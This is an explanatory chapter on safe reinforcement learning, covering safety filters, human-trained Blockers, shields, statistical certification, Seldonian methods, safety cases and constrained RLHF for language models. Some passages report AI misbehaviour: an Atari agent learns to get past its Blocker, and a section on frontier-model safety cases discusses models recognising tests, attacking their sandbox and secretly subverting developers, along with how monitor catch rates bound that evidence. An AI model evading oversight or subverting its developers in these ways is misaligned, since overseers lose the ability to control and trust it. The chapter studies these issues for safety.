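A humanoid robot with 29 joints has at least 58 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, which is too many for a grid. Researchers instead train a neural network, called a *safety critic*, to estimate whether the robot can maintain safety after an action. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes a filter that searches for the action closest to the proposed one among those the critic rates as safe. If the filter finds none within a fixed number of search steps, it switches to a learned fallback policy.

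*FAITH* (2026) tested a learned filter on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The robot detected nearby boxes with a laser scanner and updated its target joint positions 50 times a second. After a light push, it regained its balance without touching the boxes. When the critic finds no safe option, the filter tries to minimise the worst predicted harm, which is more useful than only reporting that the limit can no longer be met.

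This demonstration shows that a learned filter can run on a complex physical robot, but *FAITH* gives no safety statistics for the hardware tests, so we can't tell how often the filter fails. It also claims no formal guarantee, because the critic is an approximation. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) provides some evidence from simulation, where a learned filter greatly reduced violations during training on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, also without a formal guarantee.

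### People who block actions

When nobody can write down the rules or a model, a person can act as the shield. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this with three Atari games. For about the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones. The researchers then trained a neural network, the *Blocker*, to imitate these decisions and take over.

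The researchers chose an event to count as a catastrophe in each game. In Pong, it was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the player's own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level. Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

With oversight, the agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers applied it to other agents, including one they had trained to seek out catastrophes.

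Road Runner was harder because dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level and score more points, so the agent had a reason to get past the Blocker. An early version kept deaths low for 16 million frames. Then the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner until its pursuer killed it. The Blocker failed there, presumably because the position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight.

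The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, one-fiftieth of the 0.005 rate without oversight, but the agent still died about once every 10,000 frames. As can happen with a learned reward, training had led the agent to the cases the Blocker got wrong.

Human time is the other obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

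time = seconds per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. The number of frames per catastrophe, 166, was low because the untrained agent kept attempting catastrophes. For an agent that attempted one only every 100,000 frames, the same calculation gives about 110 days. A Blocker therefore takes longer to train when the agent is safer, unless someone deliberately creates dangerous examples.

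People still oversee robots in this way. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), systems that learn from human takeovers generally rely on the operator to watch for trouble, decide when to step in and supply the correction. The paper's method trains a second agent to do all three and keeps a person as a backup.

### When the model is wrong

A shield is only as reliable as its model. Suppose the model uses a 10% chance of slipping on the icy path, but the true chance is 20%. The lowest achievable risk from the middle lane is then 5.3%, so no policy can meet the 2% limit from there. The shield still calculates a risk of 1.18% and lets the robot go ahead.

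A barrier can fail in the same way. When the robot is 3 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 2 metres per second, the barrier gives h = 1 and requires half-strength braking. If a wet floor has halved the robot's maximum braking, the robot needs 4 metres to stop and will hit the wall at about 1 metre per second even if it brakes as hard as it can.

Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. Their shield has to work only in environments that match the abstraction, so the game counts any environment behavior that the abstraction rules out as a win for the controller. They argue that some model of which actions are unsafe is unavoidable, but that it can be much simpler than a model of the whole task. For a simulated car, the shield needed only information about which side had a wall within 60 pixels.

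A shield can also learn its model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) estimates the transition probabilities while the agent explores and recomputes the shield from them. This brings back the central problem of safe exploration, because the estimates are least reliable at the start, when the agent most needs protection. If the robot slipped on 10 of its first 100 icy steps, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 17%. A cautious shield would use that figure, which puts the lowest risk from the middle lane at 3.7%. Until it had more data, it would admit the robot only from the far lane, where the risk is about 0.9%.

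### Learning with a shield and then removing it

A shield can speed up learning by preventing long series of failures. In most of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, shielded agents learned faster than unshielded ones, but in the underwater game Seaquest the shield did not affect performance. On one grid, an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the highest reward, but the shielded agent did. Jansen and colleagues report that their shield cut the number of training episodes by orders of magnitude in experiments with Pac-Man and service robots. These benefits depend on a good model. A shield that blocks too much can keep the agent from ever trying the best safe actions.

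A post-posed shield also raises the question of how to score a blocked action. Suppose the robot is in the edge lane, its policy proposes moving towards the drop, and the shield substitutes moving away. The designer can choose between two methods:

- The agent receives a penalty for the proposed action. This teaches it to avoid such proposals, but the designer again has to choose a penalty, and the final policy may still contain unsafe actions.
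- The agent receives the ordinary reward that followed the substitute. Moving towards the drop then appears as good as moving away, so the agent has no reason to stop proposing it.

With the second method, an agent that never fell during training can walk over the drop once the shield is removed. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that both methods require keeping the shield on after training.

The Atari experiment shows that a penalty may not be enough to stop an agent from attempting catastrophic actions. After the agent had mastered Pong behind the Blocker, with a penalty for every blocked action, it still attempted a catastrophe about once every 80 episodes. Saunders and colleagues attribute this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses old knowledge as it learns from new data. During further training, the probability that the policy assigned to a catastrophic action ranged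 from one in a billion to 30%. When they stopped the learning and made the agent always choose its top-rated action, the attempts stopped. So a policy might be safe without a shield once its training has ended, but its record behind the shield would show this only if it included the blocked attempts.

Researchers disagree about whether to remove the filter after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. *CBF-RL* (2025) is meant to make the filter unnecessary after training. It uses a barrier function to correct unsafe actions during training and adds a reward term that favours actions needing no correction. The researchers then ran the trained policy without the filter on a Unitree G1 robot, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs under commands that would have made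 an ordinary policy fail. This is good evidence that a policy can learn to act safely on its own in familiar conditions, but without an active filter the robot lacks that protection in situations its training did not cover.

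## Testing and certifying a trained policy

A humanoid robot that climbs stairs without its safety filter shows that its policy can work on stairs, but not how often the policy fails. An owner who has to keep a robot's crash risk below 0.1% per trip needs evidence that the risk is that low. The owner can run the policy and count crashes, calculate the risk from a mathematical model, or combine such results with other facts in a written argument.

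| Evidence | What it certifies | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | With a stated confidence, the policy's risk is below a limit | The test trips are independent and come from the conditions of use, and nobody chose the policy by its results on them |
| Formal verification | In a mathematical model, the policy's risk is at most a stated number | The model matches the real system and includes the harm in question |
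| Safety case | The system is acceptably safe for a stated use | The evidence for each claim is sound, and the claims cover every serious route to harm |

### Counting trips without a crash

If trips are independent and each has a crash risk of p, the chance of n trips without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show that the risk is below a limit p₀, a tester makes n so large that a policy at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

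(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p₀)

For a limit of 0.1%, the right-hand side is 2.9957 ÷ 0.0010005, or about 2,994.2, so the test takes 2,995 trips. When p₀ is small, the formula is close to 3/p₀, which is where the 3/n rule of thumb comes from.

| Crash risk to rule out | Crash-free trips for 95% confidence | Crash-free trips for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
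| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.0001% | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

One robot making 50 trips a day would finish the 2,995-trip test in 60 days. The fleet operator, who needed a risk of about one in a million per trip, would have to run all 200 robots for 300 days without a crash.

The 95% confidence level means that a policy with a crash risk of 0.1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing, not that 95% of the policies that pass are safe. Suppose a company submits 1,000 policies, of which 990 have a crash risk of exactly 0.1% and ten never crash. About 49 of the 990 pass, along with the ten that never crash, so most of the policies that pass do not meet the limit.

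A policy that meets the limit can also fail the test. The long route's crash risk is 0.01% per trip, a tenth of the limit, but it has a 26% chance of crashing at least once in 2,995 trips, and one crash fails the test. A tester can instead plan a longer test that allows one crash. For the same limit and confidence, this test takes 4,742 trips, and the long route has a 92% chance of passing.

The tester has to choose between these tests before testing starts. Someone who plans 2,995 trips, sees one crash and then extends the test to 4,742 trips gives a bad policy a second chance to pass. A policy with a crash risk of exactly 0.1% passes this combined procedure 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

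Trips may not be independent even if the robot drives normally. Suppose it makes 100 trips a day for 30 days, and it crashes on every day its map server is faulty and on no other day. The 3,000 trips amount to only 30 trials. Thirty days without a crash show only, with 95% confidence, that the server is faulty on less than about 9.5% of days. The trips must also match the conditions of use, because a crash-free record in summer does not bound the risk on ice.

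Limits on the worst outcomes need even more data. Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, study a planning method that simulates many possible futures. They prove that the true average over the worst share q of outcomes is at most ε above its limit, with probability 1 − δ, if the estimate meets the limit and the planner has visited each decision point at least

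N = 4 ln(2K/δ) / (q²ε²)

times, where K is the number of costs and each step costs at most 1. With one cost, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 148,000 visits for the worst 10% of outcomes and 14.8 million for the worst 1%. These numbers are sufficient rather than necessary, but they show how quickly the burden of proof can grow as the tail gets rarer.

### Why choosing the best test result breaks the bound

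Suppose a company trains 20 policies, each with a crash risk of 0.1%, and gives each one the 2,995-trip test. Each has a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the company reports only the policy that passed, the result misleads the customer even though the calculation is correct.

Retraining and retesting a policy after each failed test has the same effect, because the engineer is also testing a series of candidates. If each test replays the same recorded situations, the policy may simply learn those situations.

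The company could make each test stricter by dividing the 5% error equally among the 20 policies. Each policy would then be allowed 0.25% and need 5,989 crash-free trips, or nearly 120,000 in total. The company would need fewer test trips if it chose one policy using any data, then tested only that policy on 2,995 new trips. The simple bound would hold again because the new trips did not influence the choice.

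### The Seldonian method

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, build this separation into the learning algorithm. They call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, which is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a tolerance δ. The algorithm a, trained on data D, must satisfy

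P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

For the delivery robot, g could be the crash risk minus 0.1%. With δ = 0.05, at most 5% of the datasets the algorithm might receive can lead it to return a policy with a crash risk above 0.1%. The 0.1% limit on crash risk and the 5% limit on mistaken approvals are separate choices.

The usual design has four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts, D₁ and D₂.
2. Use D₁ to select one candidate policy that should perform well and is likely to pass the coming test.
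3. Use D₂ to calculate an upper bound on g for that candidate, with confidence 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at or below zero. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

The second step can try thousands of policies because it evaluates none of them on D₂, but it tends to overestimate the chosen policy's chance of passing the final test. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to language models. It therefore widens the safety margin during selection, so that the candidate is less likely to fail the test.

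The third step needs a formula for the bound, and the choice matters a great deal for rare harms. Thomas and colleagues mention two standard tools. *Hoeffding's inequality* works for any measure with known upper and lower limits. For a harm scored 0 or 1, it adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the average of n trials. *Student's t-test* adds a margin proportional to the spread of the results, and assumes that their average follows a bell curve. Both give poor answers for a robot that has not crashed yet:

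| Trips, none with a crash | Exact 95% bound | Hoeffding's inequality | Student's t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 12.2% | 0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 2.2% | 0% |

Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.5 million crash-free trips to bound the crash rate below 0.1%. The t-test gives a bound of zero after any crash-free record, because identical results have no spread. Chittepu and colleagues note that the test's bell-curve assumption is reasonable for large samples. When crashes are rare, however, a sample is large enough only if it contains many of them. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *quasi-Seldonian* if its guarantee depends on a reasonable but false assumption such as this one.

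The method works well when the harm is easy to measure. In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from nine entrance exams. Three standard algorithms overrated men relative to women by about 0.3 grade points, according to *AI Safety*, the University of Massachusetts team's own account. The Seldonian algorithms kept the expected gap within 0.05 points with about 95% probability, and never returned "no solution found". This gap is easier to measure than harm from a delivery robot, because every student's grade contributes to the estimate, while almost every robot trip records zero harm.

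### Returning "no solution found"

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) points out that an algorithm that always returns "no solution found" trivially satisfies the guarantee. The objective therefore has to give this answer a low value, so that designers have a reason to look for algorithms that return it less often.

A result of "No Solution Found" is useful only if the system has something to fall back on. A delivery robot can stay parked, and an insulin pump can keep its present settings. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* does not assume that this fallback meets the safety limit, and it acknowledges that the method may not suit applications that need a decision other than the fallback. For example, a robot halfway across a road can't safely stop and wait for more data.

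The tolerance δ also applies to only one use of the algorithm. If a hospital updates a policy every month with fresh data and δ = 0.05, the chance of at least one bad update in a year could reach 46%, even if the updates are independent. The guarantee does not hold if the hospital reruns the algorithm on the same data until it returns a policy.

### Estimating a new policy's risk from old data

Testing a candidate policy on new trips can itself cause harm. A technique called *importance sampling* can sometimes estimate the candidate's risk from trips that an older policy made. It weights each trip by how likely the candidate would be to make it, relative to the older policy.

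The probability of a whole trip is a product with two factors per step: the policy's probability of choosing the action and the environment's probability of responding as it did. The environment's factors are the same for both policies, so they cancel when one product is divided by the other. The weight of a recorded trip is

w = [π_new(a₀ | s₀) × π_new(a₁ | s₁) × …] / [π_old(a₀ | s₀) × π_old(a₁ | s₁) × …]

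and the estimated risk is the average of w × c, where c is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. This estimate is correct on average as long as the old policy sometimes took every action that the new one might take. Nobody needs to know the environment's probabilities.

Rare harms make the estimate unstable. Suppose the old policy took the short route on 1% of trips, and the new one would take it on half. In 10,000 recorded trips, about 100 used the short route, and each has a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50. The new policy's true crash risk is 0.505%. Leaving out crashes on the long route, which barely change the result, the estimate depends on a handful of events:

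| Crashes in 100 short trips | Probability | Estimated risk of the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 18% | 1.0% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 1.5% or more |

Only 100 of the owner's 10,000 recorded trips provide much information about the new policy. Longer sequences of actions make the estimate less reliable because the weights multiply. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of ten recorded actions, the weight is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and one crash with that weight among the 10,000 trips adds about 10 percentage points to the estimated risk. If the old policy never took a railway crossing, the records contain no evidence about it, so the crossing adds nothing to the estimated risk even if it is dangerous.

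### An experiment with simulated diabetes

Thomas and colleagues tested a Seldonian reinforcement learning algorithm on insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. The policy was a *bolus calculator*, which sets how much insulin a person injects before a meal. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, while too much can lower it enough to cause a coma or death. They simulated the patient with a detailed model of human metabolism, and each episode was one day.

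The constraint prohibited the new policy from increasing the prevalence of low blood sugar, with extra weight on dangerously low levels. The baseline was a standard algorithm that estimated each available policy's performance by importance sampling and returned the one with the best estimate. Its reward also penalised low blood sugar, and it closely resembled the Seldonian algorithm with the constraint removed.

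In 200 trials, the standard algorithm often returned policies that increased low blood sugar, despite the penalty. Choosing the best of many noisy estimates favours policies whose harm happens to be missing from the data. The Seldonian algorithm never increased low blood sugar in these trials, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data.

With no failures in 200 trials, the failure rate in this simulator is below about 1.5% at 95% confidence. Part of that record is due to the algorithm keeping the initial policy whenever the data did not support a change with enough confidence. The improvements it found within a few months are more informative, because an algorithm that never changed the policy would have been equally safe. However, the safety constraint only compares the new policy with the initial one, so if the initial policy causes too much low blood sugar,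 a new policy that causes just as much can pass.

### Calculating the risk from a model

*Model checking* calculates the exact probability that a fixed policy will ever reach a harmful state, instead of running test trips. It needs a complete model of the environment, with every state and the probability of every move between states. Because the policy is fixed, the calculation doesn't have to consider alternative choices of action.

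Take a model of the short route with three states: moving, arrived and crashed. At each step, a moving robot keeps moving with probability 0.9, arrives with probability 0.099 and crashes with probability 0.001. Let x be the probability that a moving robot eventually crashes. It either crashes at the next step or is still moving and faces the same risk again, so

x = 0.001 + 0.9x + 0.099 × 0

which gives x = 0.001 ÷ 0.1 = 1%. For a larger model, the program solves one such equation for each state. The calculation for the icy path worked the same way, except that it used the safest action in each state instead of the policy's. Using the most dangerous action instead gives a limit that no policy can exceed.

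This result has no sampling error, so it can establish a risk of one in a billion as easily as one in a hundred. As with a shield, though, it is only as reliable as its model, whereas the statistical test needs no model of how crashes happen.

The other limit is the size of the model, as it is for reachability analysis. A model with 80 million states is manageable, but adding one pedestrian who can stand in any of a million positions raises that to 80 trillion.

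### Proofs about neural-network policies

Using a neural network doesn't make verification much harder in a small finite model, because the program can run the network once in each state and record the action. Verification is harder when positions and speeds are continuous, because there are infinitely many states and the proof must also cover the states between those the program checks.

One way to certify a policy is to find a function V, called a *certificate*, that acts as a warning level. V is never negative, is at most 1 wherever the system may start, and is at least some large number β wherever the system is unsafe. If V never rises on average as the system moves, its chance of ever reaching β is at most 1/β, so the system's chance of ever becoming unsafe is also at most 1/β. By the same rule, a gambler who starts with £1 and plays a fair game without borrowing has at most a 1% chance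 of ever holding £100.

The three-state model has a simple certificate. Let V be 1 while the robot is moving, 0 once it has arrived and β after a crash. From the moving state, the average value after one step is 0.9 + 0.001β, which is no higher than 1 as long as β is at most 100. Setting β = 100 bounds the crash risk at 1%, which is the exact risk in this case. A certificate with β = 50 is also valid, but its bound is only 2%.

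*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) applies the idea to systems that move continuously under random disturbances. Its theorem, adapted from a 2025 result by Neustroev and colleagues, concerns the probability that the system reaches its goal without first entering an unsafe state:

P(reach the goal and avoid harm) ≥ 1 − 1/β

The certificate, V, is itself a neural network. Proving a 99.9% chance of success requires V to be at least 1,000 times as high in the unsafe region as the level allowed at the start. The bound holds for the controller being tested and for the equations that describe the system, including their random disturbances.

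The program must check the condition on V everywhere, so it needs guaranteed limits on what a network can output over a whole region. Simple methods calculate these limits layer by layer and often get a range that is too wide. Suppose a network sets the brakes to max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x), where x is a sensor reading between 0 and 1. The output is always 1. But each term, taken alone, can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the calculated range for the sum is 0 to 2. From this range, the program cannot prove that the brake setting is always above 0.8, although the network is safe.

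Splitting the range of x into ten equal pieces solves the problem, because the calculated minimum in each piece is 0.9. But the number of pieces, like the number of grid points in reachability analysis, grows exponentially with the number of inputs. At ten pieces per input, a humanoid with 58 variables would need 10⁵⁸ pieces. Better methods calculate tighter ranges and split only where necessary, though solving the problem exactly is NP-hard for common kinds of network.

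A failed proof is hard to interpret because the policy may be dangerous, the search may have missed a valid certificate, or the calculated ranges may be too wide. *Training with Hard Constraints* observes that existing controllers, especially deep neural networks, often fail to achieve high probabilities of success. Engineers then retrain the controller and try the proof again, without clear guidance on what to change. Its method learns the controller as well as the certificate, so that the policy takes a form that the program can prove something about.

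### Safety cases

A test or a proof covers only part of what an owner needs to know. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

A safety case for the delivery robot might claim that it is acceptably safe on dry pavements in one town, and support this with four narrower claims:

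- The crash risk is below 0.01% per trip, based on 29,956 independent trips without a crash.
- The robot always stops before a wall, based on a proof that assumes a minimum braking strength.
- The brakes keep that strength, based on weekly inspections.
- The robot never goes out on ice, based on a temperature sensor that locks its wheels.

Writing the argument down makes it easier to see what each claim depends on. The proof about walls is worthless without the inspections, and the test record is weak evidence of safety on a day when the temperature sensor fails. If each of the four claims has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 20%. A reviewer also has to look for what the argument omits, such as the risk that somebody takes control of the robot remotely.

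Developers of language models have begun to adopt the idea of a safety case for training as well as deployment. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models). Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

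The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating procedures and investigations of incidents. According to The Indian Express, developers should review training tasks for opportunities to cheat, penalise models that exploit them, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. They should also use their own partly trained models to attack the *sandbox*, the closed environment that contains a model during training. A monitoring system should be able to pause a run automatically, and developers should keep tamper-proof records of what the agents did. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use of the model inside or outside the company.

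In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that fully adopting the proposal, which includes written dissents and approval by senior leaders, would be a great improvement on current practice. But he doubts that completing every item would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries that the proposal relies on listing risks one by one. A safety case must show that the safeguards together make harm unlikely enough, and the proposal sets no threshold like the delivery robot's 0.01%.

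By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as already in use, with a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed training to internal use and another before release. But David Robinson, a safety lead who had left the company, argued that current tests cannot guarantee safe behaviour after deployment, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*.

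OpenAI has also signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims it will assess:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring it out.
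- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends on the fourth, because a limit on the rate of subversion attempts depends on the share that monitors catch. Suppose monitors find no subversion attempts in 29,956 independent sessions. If they catch every attempt, the rate is below 0.01% per session at 95% confidence. If they catch only half, the limit rises to 0.02%, and if nobody knows what share they catch, the record gives no limit. Independence is also doubtful, because every session runs a copy of the same model, and a situation that leads one copy to attempt subversion may lead thousands to do so.

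## Separate reward and harm models for language models

A robot's bumper can detect a collision, but no sensor can detect that a language model has given dangerous advice. Developers therefore train a second model to score how harmful the language model's answers are, and constrained methods use that score as the cost.

### Learning helpfulness and harm from comparisons

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is the standard way to fit a language model to what people want. Developers take a model that has learned from a large body of text and fine-tune it on good example answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers train a *reward model* to predict their choices. If r(x, A) is its score for answer A to prompt x, the usual formula, the *Bradley–Terry model*, is

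P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, B) − r(x, A)))

If answer A scores 1 point higher than the other answer, the model predicts that 73% of people will prefer A. If it scores 2 points higher, the prediction is 88%. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers with high scores. The prompt is the state, and the whole answer is one action, after which the episode ends.

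A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone asking how to become a serial killer. One answer is complete and well organised, and the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. An annotator picking the "better" answer must first decide how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness.

Dai and colleagues instead asked annotators for two separate rankings, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Annotators also labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and an answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Agreement between annotators was 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, a modest gain over the 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. The difference was larger when researchers inspected a tenth of the labels and approved at least 90% of the separate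 ones but less than 80% of the combined ones.

The helpfulness rankings train the reward model, and the harmlessness rankings train a *cost model*, C. For a pair in which A is the more harmful answer, training minimises

−log σ(C(A) − C(B)) − log σ(s_A C(A)) − log σ(s_B C(B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term gives the more harmful answer the higher score. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it, so that zero marks the boundary.

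The language model's policy π then has to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

The KL (*Kullback–Leibler*) term keeps the model near π_ref, the version from before reinforcement learning, because maximizing the reward model's score without it tends to make the writing worse. The term is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), so an answer that has become ten times as likely loses β × ln 10, or about 2.3β points. The limit d is typically zero, or negative for extra caution, and an adjustable Lagrange multiplier enforces it.

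Dai and colleagues first wrote the limit as C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every answer. They replaced it with a limit on the average of C(x, y) because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every possible answer is safe.

### The experiment with Alpaca-7B

The original experiment began with Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and ran for three rounds. In each round, the researchers collected new comparisons, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model. From the second round on, they also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added those prompts to the training data.

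Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The researchers had designed many of these prompts to provoke harmful answers. Elo ratings based on human judgments rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. By the standard Elo formula, people would prefer the final model's answer to Alpaca-7B's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. Elo ratings based on GPT-4's judgments rose by 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

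The cost limit can't account for all of the improvement, because every round also added new data. A more direct test compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. The lowest and highest weights sacrificed one goal for the other. The middle weights, 1 and 2, did better but still did worse than the adjustable multiplier, according to GPT-4. This is reasonable evidence for adjusting the multiplier, though the test included no weights between 2 and 5 and could have missed the best fixed weight.

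### How harmless answers offset a harmful one

The delivery robot's cost was never below zero, but a cost model's scores often are. An average limit is much weaker as a result. These invented scores show two models answering the same four prompts:

| Prompt | Model A's cost | Model B's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | −6 | −1 |
| Letter to a landlord | −5 | −1 |
| History homework | −5 | −1 |
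| Making a poison | +12 | +4 |
| Average | −1 | +0.25 |

With a limit of zero, model A passes and model B fails, although model A gives the far more harmful answer about poison. If model A's bread recipe became 4 points more harmless, its answer about poison could become 4 points more harmful without changing the average.

The limit on average cost doesn't even cap the share of harmful answers. If each harmful answer has a cost of +1 and each harmless one −10, a model can answer harmfully 90% of the time and still have an average cost of −0.1. Markov's inequality doesn't help because it requires nonnegative costs. Counting negative costs as zero would stop harmless answers from offsetting harmful ones, and the designer could then set a small positive limit.

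Training Alpaca-7B does not appear to have exploited this gap on a large scale, since people judged fewer than 3% of the final answers harmful. The evidence for this is the human labels, because a far worse model could also have met the limit.

### A margin for limited data

Training estimates the average cost from a sample of prompts, so a model can appear to meet the limit by luck. Chittepu and colleagues address this with *High-Confidence Safe RLHF* (HC-RLHF), their Seldonian method for language models. During training, the model has to satisfy a pessimistic limit:

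average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ d

K depends on the required confidence and the sample sizes. The finished model then faces the usual Seldonian safety test on new prompts.

Suppose the test requires 90% confidence that the average cost is below zero. A model has an average cost of −0.5 in the test, with a standard deviation of 10. With 100 prompts, the margin of error is about 1.3, so the upper bound is +0.8 and the model fails. With 4,000 prompts, the margin is 0.2, so the upper bound is −0.3 and the model passes. The test controls only sampling error, and model A from the table above could also pass it.

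Chittepu and colleagues compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on three small language models (Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B), using the same reward and cost models for both methods. The cost model classified 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF's answers as safe on all three. When both methods gave a safe answer, HC-RLHF's had the higher reward 70.2% of the time on LLaMA3.2-3B and 92.2% of the time on Qwen2.5-3B.

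GPT-4 also compared answers from the LLaMA models:

| Judged on | HC-RLHF wins | Ties | Safe RLHF wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 100 prompts | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Harmlessness, the same 100 prompts | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Overall, prompts in eight harm categories | 28% | 55% | 17% |

The advantage in helpfulness is fairly clear, but the one in harmlessness is less certain. If the two methods were equally harmless, a split at least as uneven as 46 to 29 would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

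Chittepu and colleagues tested HC-RLHF's safety guarantee by running the method 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, allowing a 10% chance of returning a model that broke the harm limit. None of the 30 models did. If the runs were independent, this would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just enough to support the 10% claim. But the runs used resampled data, so they weren't fully independent. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

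In the other experiment, they trained LLaMA3.2-3B under five limits on average cost: 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. They ran each setting only once and acknowledge that one trial can't establish a failure rate.

### Tail risk at every token

Even a confident estimate of average harm can miss rare, severe harm. *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a measure of tail risk to training. Its method, RSA, treats each token (a word or part of a word) as an action and applies CVaR or an exponential risk measure at every token instead of once to the finished answer.

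A tail measure, such as the average harm score of the worst 10% of outcomes, becomes much stricter when it is applied at every step of an answer instead of once to the whole answer. Suppose an answer is harmful, with a score of 1, only if it takes two unlikely steps, each with a 10% chance. The chance of harm is 1%, so the worst 10% of answers have an average score of 0.1. The repeated measure starts from the last step and works backwards. After the first unlikely step, the worst 10% of continuations are all harmful, so that position gets a value of 1. The worst 10% of openings all take that step, so the whole answer also gets a value of 1, ten times the value from applying the measure once. Over hundreds of tokens, the result can come close to the score of the worst possible continuation.

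RSA trains the model for helpfulness first and then adjusts it for safety. It uses a form of *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which learns from comparisons without separate reward and cost models. To do this, the derivation replaces the cost of each token with the ratio between the probabilities that two versions of the model give it. The tail measure in the final training formula therefore applies to how far the safety-trained model moves from the helpful one, and only indirectly to harm. The printed derivation also drops a minus sign in front of the cost, so the formula for the final policy needs checking before use.

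Zhang and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 comparisons and tested it against Safe RLHF's published models and several DPO-based methods, including SACPO, which also trains for helpfulness and safety in two stages but ignores tail risk. They used DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to score answers to 129 ordinary prompts and 83 that tend to provoke harmful answers. They report that RSA balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than Safe RLHF and SACPO, with less variation in its harmlessness scores.

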